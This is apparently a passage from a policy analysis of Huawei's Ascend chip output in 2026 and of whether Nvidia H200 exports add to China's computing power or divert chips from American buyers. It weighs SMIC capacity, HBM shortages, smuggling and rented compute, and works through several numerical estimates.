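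A rough calculation suggests that SMIC can make enough dies for the chips in Epoch AI's estimate, but perhaps with little to spare. A standard wafer holds about 140 dies the size of the 950's, of which about 42 would work at a 30% yield. With the same assembly losses as before, Huawei's 1.07 million 950s would need around 5,300 wafers a month. The 910Cs would need another 3,700 if Huawei had no TSMC dies left. The total of 9,000 is well below even the lowest estimate of SMIC's capacity, but above the 7,000 wafers a month that Morgan Stanley expected SMIC to produce in 2025, mainly for Ascend.

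SMIC is also slow. JP Morgan estimates that SMIC takes about eight months to turn a new wafer into a finished Ascend chip, compared with three months for similar processes at TSMC. Chips that ship in December 2026 therefore started in about April, so output in 2026 depends on SMIC's capacity in late 2025 and early 2026.

The two shortages may affect different chips. HBM supply clearly limits the 950DT. If the 950PR doesn't use HBM, its shortage must have another cause, probably SMIC's limited capacity. In that case, more HBM would improve Huawei's mix of chips but wouldn't raise the total much until SMIC expanded too.

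### How the forecasts have held up

| Forecast | Ascends in 2025 | Ascends in 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| US Commerce Department, June 2025 | 200,000 (all Chinese AI chips) | none given |
| Patel and colleagues, September 2025 | 805,000 | under 1 million without more foreign HBM |
| McGuire, December 2025, median case | 400,000 | 1 million |
| McGuire, December 2025, high case | 800,000 | 2 million |
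| Epoch AI, 2026 | 800,000 | 1.5 million |

Huawei doesn't publish its production, so forecasts can only be checked against later estimates. The Commerce Department's figure for 2025 looks much too low. McGuire described his high case for that year as double the highest public estimate, but SemiAnalysis had published a number close to his high case three months earlier. For 2026, Epoch AI's count falls halfway between his median and high cases. His high case put Huawei at 4% of Nvidia's computing power that year, almost the same as Epoch AI's estimate, while his median case implies about 2%.

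Patel and colleagues were right that HBM would be scarce. They expected CXMT to make enough in 2026 for only 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs. Epoch AI later put the number of 950DTs with Chinese HBM at 240,000, and each 950DT needs somewhat less memory than a 910C. But Patel and colleagues also predicted that Huawei would make fewer chips in 2026 than in 2025, and it seems to have made many more. They dismissed LPDDR as unsuitable for the leading language models, but Huawei designed its best-selling chip around slower memory. The stockpile also lasted longer than they expected, and smuggling continued.

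Their prediction may just have been early. When the stockpile is gone, Huawei can't repeat the 430,000 910Cs that supply more than a third of its computing power for 2026. Growth in 2027 then depends on CXMT, more 950PRs and smuggling. Also, while the number of chips Huawei makes nearly doubled in 2026, their total computing power grew by only about 60%, from about 550,000 H100-equivalents in 2025, if a 910B counts as half a 910C.

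Since the summer, the news about Huawei's chip designs has been better than the news about its production. In September it moved the Ascend 960DT forward from late 2027 to the first quarter of that year. If the chip is twice as fast as the 950, Nvidia's expected 2027 lead in rated speed will fall from 17.5 times to about 9 times once it is available. Given SMIC's eight-month cycle, Huawei must have started the wafers by about July 2026, so production was already under way when it announced the new date. But the earlier date is little evidence of how many chips Huawei can make, and Huawei admitted at the same event that supply could not keep up with demand (Peddie 2026, *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*).

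DeepSeek's behaviour is the best sign that Huawei's software is improving. In 2025, Patel and colleagues reported that DeepSeek still ran most of its traffic on Western chips. DeepSeek optimised its V4 model, released in April 2026, for Ascend and CANN, and gave Huawei early access that it didn't give Nvidia. Tom's Hardware reports that DeepSeek's own infrastructure now runs on Ascend. DeepSeek also plans to install at least 160,000 950DTs in a data centre in Inner Mongolia. These chips are for running models, and leading Chinese laboratories still train mostly on Nvidia chips. The order equals half of the 950DTs in Epoch AI's estimate for 2026, so Huawei will struggle to fill it soon while also supplying its other customers.

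CXMT's progress is disappointing by comparison. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese semiconductor industry gears up for domestic HBM3 production* had described it as on track to make HBM3, but by November 2026 no Chinese company was making HBM in volume, and nobody had confirmed any production at XMC. Epoch AI's figure of 240,000 950DTs therefore looks optimistic, since they need almost a million stacks of HBM. CXMT has moved on to samples of HBM3E, a newer generation, and expected to begin limited production by the end of the year. Only 20% to 30% of the samples work, compared with about 70% at SK Hynix, and they perform more like HBM3, according to The Standard's *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields*.

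CXMT also has a financial reason to limit its HBM production. Each wafer yields more than three times as much ordinary memory as HBM, and ordinary memory has been extremely profitable during the worldwide shortage. Wang and colleagues expect CXMT to expand HBM production anyway, because the government wants it to. CXMT's prospectus for its 2026 share sale did not mention HBM.

### What would break the forecasts

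Most forecasts of a lasting Huawei deficit assume that China stays short of HBM and can't get past 5 nm before 2030. Several developments could prove them wrong:

- **Chinese EUV machines.** Epoch AI expects these after 2030. If they came earlier, SMIC could make denser and more efficient chips with fewer steps. It would still need years to install enough machines and get good yields.
- **Much more HBM.** If CXMT's yield rose from 25% to SK Hynix's 70%, the same wafers would give almost three times as much memory. Epoch AI already assumes some improvement by 2028. CXMT could also switch more of its factories to HBM, since even 100,000 wafers a month would be only about a fifth of its capacity in 2028. A decision in Washington to relax the HBM controls would help Huawei sooner than either.
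- **AI methods that need less memory bandwidth.** Huawei could then sell more chips with LPDDR, and SMIC would become the main limit. Patel and colleagues estimated that SMIC's dies could support over 5 million 910Cs in 2026 if memory were no obstacle. That would be about 3.8 million H100-equivalents, or 16% of Nvidia's output. Nvidia would benefit from such methods as well.
- **Better software for Ascend.** This wouldn't change the number of H100-equivalents, but it could change what they are worth. If Chinese laboratories began training their leading models on Ascend, that would be strong evidence that rated speed had become a fair measure of Huawei's chips.
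- **Delays at Nvidia.** Its faster Rubin Ultra systems have reportedly slipped to 2028, and Nvidia may give the chip less memory than it planned. Delays would narrow the ratio without giving China any more computing power.

The forecasts would also overestimate Huawei if governments stopped most of the smuggling, CXMT's yields stayed where they are, or SMIC gave more of its wafers to Huawei's rivals.

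## Whether American chips replace Chinese computing power or add to it

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, which suggests that China would gain from almost any chip it can import, though this depends partly on whether Huawei is sold out. If Huawei is sold out, a company that buys H200s leaves more Ascends for other Chinese buyers, but if Huawei has chips to spare, it can lose an order and make fewer chips as a result.

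An export ban achieves little if the target country can get an equivalent product elsewhere, a problem export-control specialists call foreign availability. Rhodium Group's *Back to the future* notes that the Biden administration played this argument down, while the Trump administration has revived it. The displacement share, d, measures the problem on a scale from 0, if every chip sold adds to China's computing power, to 1, if none does.

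### Whether Huawei has chips left to sell

Eric Xu, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, said in September 2026 that the company couldn't meet even Chinese demand and so had no plan for a full expansion abroad (Tom's Hardware, *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*). Liang (2026) reported in August that the older 910C chip was sold out (*Huawei's Ascend 910C sold out in China*).

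Prices are better evidence of demand for Huawei's chips than the company's own statements, because Huawei benefits from sounding popular. The price of the Ascend 950DT rose by about 60% in three months, to around 250,000 yuan ($37,300), according to *Huawei-Aktie* (2026), a German market report that cites Bloomberg. Mint's *China's AI chipmakers raise prices as high-bandwidth memory shortage bites* reports increases of 20% to 50% over two months. Much of the rise comes from higher costs, since Chinese chipmakers buy high-bandwidth memory (HBM) on the grey market, typically at several times the price paid outside China, and pass the expense on. The 60% rise therefore doesn't prove that demand grew.

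It does show how few alternatives buyers have. A 950DT now costs about as much as Nvidia's B200, which has 4.5 times its rated speed, yet DeepSeek still plans to install the 950DT in large numbers. The price of the cheaper 950PR, which may not use HBM, had already risen by about 20% by May, which Tom's Hardware attributes to demand. Smaller suppliers are rationing their chips. Iluvatar CoreX doubled its 2026 shipments to ByteDance to 100,000 chips and gave up some it had set aside for itself.

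Chinese companies also want far more Nvidia chips than they can get. By December 2025 they had ordered more than 2 million H200s, about three times Nvidia's stock, according to ServerNews' *Потребность китайских компаний в H200 в несколько раз выше запасов NVIDIA*. Nvidia planned to charge about 1.5 million yuan for a module of eight. By October 2026, sellers on the mainland were asking four times that for a server with eight, though a server also includes other parts.

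That month, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had more than 3 million RTX PRO 5500s, a workstation chip that Nvidia can still sell in China, on order for over $35 billion. Orders from all Chinese customers exceeded 6 million. The companies want the chip mainly for inference (running trained models), which Chinese chips are supposed to handle well enough, according to The Indian Express' *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over $35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders*. Chinese buyers had previously shown little interest in cut-down Nvidia chips because they seemed poor value, as NDTV Profit's *Banned From Top AI Chips, Chinese Giants Just Dropped $35 Billion* points out.

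These orders probably overstate what the companies need. One source said that Nvidia had warned its partners to expect only 5% to 10% of what they asked for, which would give buyers good reason to order more than they need. But even if half the H200 orders were excess, the other million would exceed Huawei's entire output for 2026. At the volumes the January rule allows, Huawei would very likely still have sold everything it made.

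The November 2026 rule on remote access tests this in reverse by taking Nvidia chips away. Tencent had planned to spend at least 30 billion yuan (about $4.5 billion) on Nvidia chips in 2027. It is now considering moving up to half of that budget to Chinese suppliers, and would move most of it if it lost access to Nvidia chips altogether, according to The Straits Times' *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips*. The displacement share looks high only for Tencent, because Chinese chipmakers can't expand fast enough to fill the new orders and Tencent would mostly be taking chips from other Chinese buyers.

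Three people familiar with the plans expect total AI investment by Chinese cloud companies to slow, and Alibaba may lower its long-term target for data centres. This suggests that Chinese chips cannot fill the gap, because if they could, the spending would move to Huawei and its rivals without slowing. The rule has also worsened the domestic shortage, because TSMC has suspended some advanced orders from Chinese chip designers.

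### Rented and smuggled chips

An H200 can also replace an American chip that a Chinese company would have rented abroad or bought from a smuggler. Both sources are large compared with Huawei's output.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates smuggling in two ways, from reports of chips leaving legitimate supply chains and from the number and size of sellers in China. Most of the uncertainty in its estimates comes from not knowing how much smuggling goes undetected. In *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, King (2026) thinks the true figure for rented chips is near the bottom of a very wide range. The top of that range is everything cloud companies had available to rent to anyone. An October study by the Institute for Progress (IFP), described in ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*, and ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* give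 higher figures for later in the year.

| Estimate | Covers | H100-equivalents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Epoch AI | Smuggled into China through 2025 | 660,000 (290,000 to 1.6 million) |
| King | Rented, May 2026 | 670,000 (at most 9 million) |
| IFP | Rented, 2026 | 1 million |
| ChinaTalk | Rented, November 2026 | 1.2 million |

There is some evidence that legal sales reduce smuggling. While the US blocked H20 sales to China between April and July 2025, smugglers reportedly moved over $1 billion of chips into the country. When the US lifted the block, grey-market demand seemed to fall. Epoch AI doesn't know whether that demand recovered after China restricted the H20.

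Nobody has measured how much a legal sale reduces either source, but an example shows roughly what d could be. Suppose Nvidia sells China 500,000 H200s, and that this cuts smuggling by a fifth from its estimated 2025 level of 480,000 H100-equivalents and cuts renting by 5%:

Ascends not made: 0

Chips not smuggled: 20% of 480,000 = 96,000

Chips not rented: 5% of 1.2 million = 60,000

d = 156,000 / 500,000 ≈ 0.31

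China would gain 344,000 H100-equivalents. For the displacement share, d, to reach 0.5, the sale would have to cut smuggling by about 40%. A share between 0.1 and 0.4 therefore seems reasonable for 2026. That range is much closer to IFP's view that exports add to China's supply than to Jensen Huang's view that Huawei would fill the gap. Almost all of the displaced chips would be other American chips rather than Huawei's.

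### How the November rule makes legal chips more valuable

If officials enforce the rule, a Chinese company that buys H200s will no longer have a large rented cluster to give up. In the example above, d would fall to 0.19 and China's gain would rise to 404,000, so each chip sold would add about 17% more computing power than before.

Each chip would also matter more if China lost its rented chips, because it would have less computing power in total. ChinaTalk estimates that rented chips make up a third of the computing power China can use to train its most advanced models, which implies a total of about 3.6 million H100-equivalents. The 600,000 H200s waiting in Hong Kong would add 17% to that total. If China lost all its rented chips, the H200s would add 25% to what remained and replace half of the loss.

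Licensing more H200s could therefore undo much of what the rule achieves. ByteDance and Alibaba had applied to install 1.12 million H200s in their own data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, which would have roughly doubled the computing power China gets from abroad. BIS returned the applications without acting on them. The rule also stops renting from growing. IFP had expected rented computing power to rise by 1.8 million H100-equivalents, to 2.8 million, by the end of 2027. That increase is about twice what Huawei will make in 2026.

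Chinese AI companies already report delays. According to Lin's *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models*, Zhipu's next model, GLM-5.5, has missed its November date, and the gap between Moonshot's major releases could grow from six months to more than a year if the company loses all its computing power abroad. Chips may not be the only cause, since American companies have also been stopping Chinese developers from training on the output of American models, which probably has a quicker effect.

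How much the rule raises the value of a legal chip depends on how much renting it stops. Chinese companies can still rent chips in data centres inside the United States, which the rule doesn't cover (The National Law Review, 2026). The exemption for recommender systems could also be large. DayOne, which runs the two biggest sites in the Malaysian state of Johor, gets 69% of its revenue from a customer that ChinaTalk thinks is ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. If companies that can no longer rent buy smuggled chips instead, legal sales would have more smuggled chips to replace, which would push d back up.

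### What imports would cost Huawei

Because Huawei is sold out, imports would probably reduce its prices before they reduced its sales. At its planned price of about $27,000, an H200 would cost less than Huawei's 950DT does now, and it has twice the rated speed and 20% more memory bandwidth. If anyone in China could buy H200s at that price, Huawei would have to cut the 950DT's price by 40%, to about $22,500, to offer the same memory bandwidth per dollar, or by 63%, to $14,000, to offer the same rated speed per dollar.

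Several million H200s might do this, but a few hundred thousand wouldn't, because most buyers would still have to go without. In May, Huawei expected $12 billion of revenue from AI chips in 2026, up from $7.5 billion in 2025, so a 40% price cut on everything it sells would cost it nearly $5 billion. Huawei might also stop making the chips that need the most expensive grey-market memory, which would start to raise d.

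Huawei's lost revenue affects China's future computing power only if it slows the company down. If it reduced Huawei's 2030 output by even 5% from Epoch AI's generous estimate, China would lose 600,000 to 900,000 H100-equivalents in that year alone, more than it would gain from buying 500,000 H200s now. But China would already have had the H200s for several years, which matters a lot if those years are the important ones.

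The government would probably make up much of the lost money. Xu said China couldn't let others decide whether it gets chips, and that the government, the industry and Huawei are aiming for complete self-sufficiency, according to Boursorama's *Huawei affirme que la demande en puces d'IA dépasse l'offre*. Beijing has told local governments to build data centres somewhat ahead of demand and encourages them with subsidies. More than 30 cities are doing so, according to Sinolytics' *China's AI compute centers*. State-backed buyers can keep ordering Ascends even when an H200 is better value. Huawei is also paying Chinese companies to develop lithography machines, which suggests it is planning beyond next year's sales.

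State support has limits, though. Kyle Chan of Brookings told a House committee in April 2026 that Chinese AI laboratories are short of money as well as chips. Alibaba planned to invest about $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone. Because private companies have such tight budgets, the government would have to spend a lot to keep them buying Ascends at today's prices if cheaper H200s were on sale.

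HBM supply and SMIC's capacity, rather than money, currently limit Huawei's output, so more revenue would help only as fast as Chinese suppliers could turn it into working factories. Selling H200s would hurt Huawei most if it made CXMT and SMIC doubt that their AI products would find buyers. That seems unlikely at present, because the government is directing both companies towards AI chips and Chinese buyers are asking for millions more chips than they can get.

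### How hard it is to switch

American chips can add to China's total computing power and still deprive Huawei of feedback from demanding customers, which d doesn't measure. If DeepSeek trains its next model on H200s, Huawei can sell the Ascends DeepSeek would have used to someone else, but a less demanding customer will find fewer of their faults. Huang's argument for selling is strongest on this point, and it depends on how much work it takes to switch between companies' chips.

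Training on Huawei's chips has taken considerable work. A column in the Taipei Times (2025) noted that DeepSeek failed to train R2 on Ascends, then used Nvidia chips for training and Huawei's for inference. Training a large model needs thousands of chips to work together reliably for weeks. Paul Triolo, a consultant quoted by Lin, calls 2027 "a critical year" for finding out whether Huawei's systems can do that. Xu expects many Chinese developers to start training on the 950DT that year.

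Inference is much easier to move. Alibaba's and Tencent's cloud services offered DeepSeek's V4 within hours of its release. DeepSeek had optimised the model for Ascend, but published it in standard formats that also work with Nvidia's software, so its users don't have to use Huawei's chips. Huang's fear that Chinese models will spread Ascends around the world therefore looks exaggerated, as does his hope that they would spread Nvidia's chips. Tencent says its cloud business mainly does inference, and that its more efficient models need a "surprisingly limited number" of Chinese chips, according to The Straits Times' *Tencent says new US chip curbs won’t hurt cloud revenue*. Tencent still expects the November rule to slow the training of its next model.

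Huawei's chief semiconductor scientist, Liao Heng, says that CUDA matters less than it did two years ago because of new tools and methods for training, according to 田's *美禁令催出「中國版輝達」？*. Liao has an interest in saying so, but the behaviour of Chinese companies partly supports his claim. Tencent has considered moving half of its Nvidia budget in one year, which it wouldn't do if switching were prohibitively expensive.

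The same companies are still ordering Nvidia chips by the million, so learning to use Ascends hasn't locked them in either, but it has given them a second option. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) argues that the adaptation is now institutionalised, so tightening controls further achieves less. If that is right, loosening them would also achieve less than it would have in 2023, because companies that have already paid to support Ascend have little reason to abandon that support.

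### What Beijing's import limits show

Chinese officials have repeatedly stopped companies from buying chips they wanted. In September 2025 China's internet regulator told ByteDance, Alibaba and others to cancel their orders for the RTX Pro 6000D, a chip Nvidia had designed for China, according to The Decoder's *China orders Bytedance and Alibaba to cancel Nvidia AI chip purchases*. When Trump allowed H200 sales that December, Chinese officials held emergency meetings. One proposal would have made companies buy a set number of Chinese chips with each H200, according to Business Standard's *Nvidia aims to begin H200 chip shipments to China by mid-February* (2025).

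By May 2026 the two governments' rules contradicted each other. Washington required Chinese buyers to use H200s inside China, while Beijing had told them to use Nvidia hardware only in their operations abroad. No H200s had arrived by then. Beijing later let in a limited number of them for training.

This is strong evidence that Beijing will give up computing power to protect its chip industry. This aim also fits how officials treat different uses: they allow imports for training, where Ascends are weakest, and prefer Chinese chips for inference, where Ascends sell best. The H200s Beijing admits are therefore especially likely to add to China's computing power, because they do work that few Ascends could have done.

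But officials can't be protecting Huawei's current sales, since it has no chips left to sell. They are more likely to be worried about its prices, software and future customers, or that Washington will cut off supplies again. The chips in Hong Kong may also be useful in trade talks. The motive matters for American policy because, if Beijing fears for Huawei's future, Huang and David Sacks are right that sales would hurt the company. Beijing's limits are only weak evidence about whether Huawei could survive the competition if its main fear is dependence.

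The limits also don't show what Chinese companies would buy if they were free to choose. The American and Chinese governments caused Nvidia's collapse in the Chinese market, so the unfilled orders are a better guide to what buyers prefer than that collapse is.

China came closest to a freer market for AI chips in 2024, when Nvidia could still sell its cut-down chips there. Nvidia legally delivered about a million that year, while Huawei made about 200,000 Ascend 910Bs, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*. In 2025 Huawei made about 800,000 Ascends. The US block on the H20 that April can't explain much of the increase. SMIC is so slow that chips started after the block would have been ready only in December, although Huawei could have packaged the dies it already had more quickly. So Huawei grew fast even after a year in which Nvidia outsold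 it five to one. However, the Nvidia chips it competed with were much weaker than the H200, and Huawei had a large stock of foreign memory that it has now mostly used up.

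## Whether chips for China reduce supply for American buyers

China would gain computing power from most of the H200s it imported. How much American buyers would lose depends mainly on whether Nvidia already has the chips in stock or must make them. In March 2026 the Institute for Progress (IFP) published the most detailed public study of this question. IFP concluded that making new H200s for China almost certainly reduces the supply of more advanced chips to American buyers, but found only weak evidence that selling H200s already in stock reduces their supply. Both findings apply to the short run, when suppliers can't add factories or memory lines.

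### What counts as diversion

The January 2026 rule provides no method for checking an exporter's promise that its sales won't reduce American supply, so IFP proposes one. IFP defines a sale as diverting supply if it uses up stock that an American customer would have bought, or if making the chips uses capacity that would otherwise have produced similar or better chips for American customers. The rule protects chips for use in the United States, so an American company's data centre in Europe counts only if it serves American users.

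For newly made chips, IFP looks for three conditions:

- The Chinese and American orders need at least one of the same inputs.
- At least one of those shared inputs is scarce.
- American customers would otherwise have received chips made with it.

IFP thinks that all three very probably held in 2026.

### Identical parts and shared equipment

The H200 and the newer B200 use exactly the same memory part, a stack of eight HBM3e dies. Nvidia decides which chip gets each stack, so it can build more H200s and fewer B200s without asking a supplier to change anything. IFP calls this unit rivalry.

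Other chips use different parts that are made on the same machines. IFP calls this capacity rivalry, and generally uses the term when two chips share about 70% or more of the equipment. TSMC makes the H200's logic die on a 4 nm process and Rubin's on a 3 nm process, but its advanced processes share 85% to 90% of their tools. SK Hynix and Micron, which together have close to 80% of the HBM market, make the memory dies for HBM3e and the newer HBM4 on the same process. Rubin can't use the H200's HBM3e, but each wafer made into HBM3e leaves one fewer for HBM4.

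When two chips use the same part, Nvidia can move it from one to the other almost immediately. Shared production equipment takes longer to reassign because TSMC and the memory makers plan production well in advance. IFP therefore expects a short run of H200s to affect mainly the supply of B200s, and sustained Chinese demand to affect the supply of many more chips.

Which American buyers lose supply depends on whose capacity Nvidia uses. If Nvidia makes H200s for China with capacity it has already booked, its own customers get fewer Blackwells and Rubins. If it books more from suppliers that are already full, Google or Amazon might get fewer of their own AI chips, or Apple might get fewer iPhone chips. xAI, which buys almost all its AI chips from Nvidia, would be more exposed in the first case.

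### How 100,000 H200s cost 75,000 B200s

An H200 needs six stacks of HBM3e and a B200 needs eight. If the number of stacks is fixed, making 100,000 H200s means giving up:

100,000 × 6 / 8 = 75,000 B200s

On 8-bit numbers, a B200 performs about 4,500 trillion operations per second and an H200 about 1,979. The computing power lost for each unit exported is therefore:

(0.75 × 4,500) / 1,979 ≈ 1.7

China gains 100,000 H100-equivalents and American buyers lose about 170,000. The loss is larger because a B200 provides more computing power per stack of memory than an H200. By the same method, IFP puts the ratio of American loss to Chinese gain at nearly 2 for AMD's MI355X and Amazon's Trainium3, and close to 2.6 for Microsoft's Maia 200. Those chips compete with the H200 for memory less directly because they use different memory stacks.

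IFP describes its figures as maximum losses. They assume that HBM is the input limiting production, that memory makers can't produce more of it, and that all the freed memory would go into chips for American buyers. Changing one assumption at a time gives these results:

| Change to the assumptions | American loss from 100,000 H200s (H100-equivalents) |
| --- | --- |
| None | 170,000 |
| A quarter of the freed memory would have served buyers elsewhere | 128,000 |
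| Logic dies are scarce and HBM is not | 114,000 |
| Memory makers produce half of the stacks as extra output | 85,000 |
| The freed memory capacity would have gone to Rubin | up to 440,000 |

The third row follows from the chips' design. An H200 has one large logic die and a B200 has two of about the same size, so making 100,000 H200s would mean making 50,000 fewer B200s. American buyers would still lose slightly more computing power than China gained. If two assumptions both fail, as in the earlier example of an order half met by expansion, the loss can fall well below China's gain.

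The last row shows that 1.7 is no longer really a maximum. A Rubin has 96 memory dies, in eight stacks of 12, while an H200 has 48. If memory makers could switch from one type to the other die for die, making 100,000 H200s would mean 50,000 fewer Rubins, each with almost nine times an H100's rated speed. Factories can't switch that neatly, because HBM4 needs different processing and customers have to approve it. The true loss would therefore be smaller, but it could still be well above 170,000 H100 equivalents.

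### What is scarce in late 2026

Memory is the clearest shortage. In October 2026, SK Hynix told investors that its HBM and ordinary memory were effectively sold out through 2029 (Korea JoongAng Daily, *SK hynix says DRAM, HBM booked through 2029*, 2026). Customers wanted more than twice what it could supply (董, *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会*, 2026), and it had already agreed HBM volumes and prices for 2027 (권 and 박, *SK하이닉스 "2029년까지 D램·HBM 완판…5년 넘는 계약도 요청"*, 2026). A memory maker benefits from appearing sold out, but SK Hynix also reported an 80% operating margin (SK hynix, 2026), which would be very hard to earn without a real shortage.

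Some customers are responding by using shorter stacks, which SK Hynix says lets them build more AI chips from the same amount of memory. Shorter stacks also increase the number of Rubins that could be built with the memory used in H200s. With eight-die stacks, the memory dies in 100,000 H200s would be enough for 75,000 Rubins instead of 50,000, although each Rubin would have less memory.

Advanced logic chips are scarce too. C.C. Wei of TSMC said in November 2025 that demand was about three times what the company could produce. CNAS's *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026) reports that TSMC had run its 3 nm lines near or above full capacity since late 2025, partly by delaying maintenance. Wei said in April that supply would not meet demand until 2027, and said in October that he expected demand for advanced processes to stay strong.

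The H200 is made with an older process in TSMC's 5 nm family, where capacity is probably less scarce. That family's share of TSMC's revenue fell from 36% to 28% between the first and third quarters of 2026, while 3 nm's share rose from 25% to 33%. TSMC is converting some of its 5 nm equipment to support 3 nm production, according to the Taiwanese news site UDN. Large H200 orders could slow that conversion, but American buyers would notice only months later.

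The packaging shortage has eased the most. Packaging was the main limit on AI chips in 2023, but by May 2026 CNAS cited a description of it as "tight but easing". In October TSMC said that demand for its CoWoS packaging was still strong and that it would work with customers to provide enough, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026). The American company Amkor does most of the packaging of H200s for China, which relieves TSMC of some of the demand, although IFP doesn't know how much capacity Amkor has.

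Nvidia's purchases also support IFP's assumption that memory is the input to count. Its commitments to suppliers rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in the three months to late October, mainly because of multiyear memory contracts, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026).

However, the H200 and the B200 are competing less directly for memory. SK Hynix expects HBM4 to become its main HBM product in the last quarter of 2026, and as Nvidia moves to Rubin, fewer of its new chips will use the same memory stacks as the H200. If Nvidia were left with HBM3e that no newer chip could use, putting it into H200s would take very little memory from American buyers. There is no public sign of such a surplus, and sales of Blackwell Ultra, which also uses HBM3e, are still growing.

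### Chips already in stock

Nvidia had about 700,000 H200s in stock in late 2025 because buyers had switched to newer chips. Combined sales of the H100 and H200 fell from 791,000 in the third quarter of 2024 to 127,000 a year later, and to 23,000 in the last quarter of 2025. Meanwhile, customers were waiting for 3.6 million Blackwells. Nvidia said in 2025 that it could fill every H100 and H200 order without delay (Mujtaba, *NVIDIA Debunks Reports of H100/H200 AI GPUs Being Sold Out*). So Americans could apparently have bought these chips but mostly chose not to.

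Rental prices suggest that the chips were still useful. The median on-demand price of an H200 rose from about $3.20 an hour at the end of 2024 to $4.00 a year later, although older chips normally get cheaper. In February 2026, Nvidia executives said that even Hopper chips were sold out in the cloud.

A cloud company that rented out an H200 around the clock at $4.00 an hour would take in $27,000, the chip's reported price in China, in a little over nine months. It would also have to pay for servers, electricity and staff, and many customers negotiate lower rates. Even so, it is odd that American cloud companies left so many H200s unsold. Perhaps they had limited space in powered data centres and were saving it for Blackwells. In that case, they preferred the newer chips but might still have bought H200s at a low enough price.

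The Chinese price of $27,000 for an H200 is below the $30,000 to $34,000 that American sellers ask online, but far above the $17,000 to $19,000 at which some customers can reportedly buy one. The price therefore doesn't show whether sales to China reduce supply for American buyers. IFP recommends that BIS ask Nvidia for its American orders and prices, which outsiders can't see.

IFP counts a sale as diversion if even one American customer would have bought the chips at the Chinese price but couldn't. That may be a sensible way to enforce the rule, but it is a poor measure of harm. If one American company wanted 1,000 of the 700,000 chips, the whole stock would count as diverted, even though selling the other 699,000 to China would take no chips from American buyers.

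The finding may also be out of date. CNAS reported in May that Meta planned to keep some older data centres running longer because it couldn't get new servers fast enough. As the shortage of new chips gets worse, American buyers have more reason to accept old ones.

### The H200s made in early 2026

Nvidia made about 250,000 new H200s by early March 2026. By IFP's method, their memory could have gone into 187,500 B200s, equivalent to about 426,000 H100s. That is a little under 2% of Epoch AI's estimate of Nvidia's output for the year.

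Some of these H200s probably used logic dies that TSMC had already made. Trump announced the policy on 8 December, and TSMC takes about three months to turn a wafer into a finished chip, so without existing dies Nvidia would have had to start making all 250,000 almost immediately. Using existing dies takes no wafers from American buyers, but finishing the chips still requires memory and packaging.

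China didn't benefit from the chips for some time. In July a senior US official told Congress that "very few" H200s had been shipped to mainland China or Hong Kong, according to Quaggin (2026). Unless Nvidia sold the new H200s elsewhere, they sat unused for at least four months while American companies waited for Blackwells. Similarly, any of the 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong that Nvidia made with scarce memory have reduced the computing power available to American buyers without yet giving China any.

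The best evidence that American customers would get the capacity if Nvidia didn't use it for China is what happened in March. Beijing had not approved imports of H200s, so Nvidia stopped making them and moved the TSMC capacity to Vera Rubin, which OpenAI, Google and other American companies had ordered. A person familiar with the decision said Nvidia had to put certain sales first, "especially when there's a shortage of supply for its advanced stuff".

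This shows that Nvidia treats the two chips as alternatives, but it doesn't show how many Rubins Nvidia gained by giving up H200s. Rubin's logic die uses a different process, so the switch probably took some time to produce finished chips. Later that month Jensen Huang said Nvidia was restarting H200 production for China. The company hasn't said how many H200s it has made since.

Nvidia may not have needed to make many more chips to cover the sales to China that BIS approved. Its old stock and the new chips came to 950,000, assuming it sold none elsewhere, while BIS approved about 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips. If the 600,000 chips in Hong Kong came from that supply, at most 350,000 were left. A large new round of sales would therefore probably require new production, and the evidence that this diverts supply from American buyers is much stronger than it is for sales from stock.

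### Nvidia's reply

Nvidia denies that its foreign sales reduce American supply. In September 2025 it opposed the GAIN AI Act, a bill to give American buyers priority in buying advanced chips. "We never deprive American customers in order to serve the rest of the world," a spokesperson said, according to Technology Magazine's *Why is Nvidia Opposing the GAIN AI Act?*. The company also said that its worldwide sales expand the market, according to Gizmodo, and that selling the weaker H20 had no effect on its supply of other products, according to Tom's Hardware.

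Nvidia gave a similar answer about the H200 in December 2025, saying it was managing its supply chain so that licensed sales to China would have "no impact on our ability to supply customers in the United States", according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA H200 AI GPUs Witness Massive Demand In China*. A Reuters report carried by LexisNexis said Nvidia had told Chinese customers that it would add H200 production capacity and start taking orders for that capacity in the second quarter of 2026.

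Nvidia can add capacity for China without reducing American supply only if its suppliers have capacity to spare. If they don't, Nvidia's extra capacity comes from another company. Nvidia could then keep its promise to its own customers while Google received fewer of the chips it designs. The January rule covers this case because it refers to global foundry capacity, not just Nvidia's share. CNAS doubts that any exporter could credibly certify that its sales cause no such loss as long as all AI chips depend on the same limited inputs.

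American buyers could also pay more. TechInsights' *Trump Approves H200 Exports to China* says that Chinese buyers compete directly with existing customers, and that the extra demand might let Nvidia raise its prices enough to cover the 25% charge.

Nvidia's statements to investors in November 2026 are hard to reconcile with its denials. The investment bank Jefferies estimated that the new rule on remote access could cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion the following year, or 10% to 14% of annual data-centre sales at the latest quarter's rate. Colette Kress replied that the rule would not affect total revenue because of the backlog of orders for chips such as Vera Rubin, according to The Vanguard USA (2026). "With demand far exceeding supply, we expect our performance to remain strong," she said on the earnings call, as quoted in NDTV Profit's *'Momentum Is Real'*.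 Nvidia also raised its forecast for revenue growth in the next financial year from about 70% to 75%.

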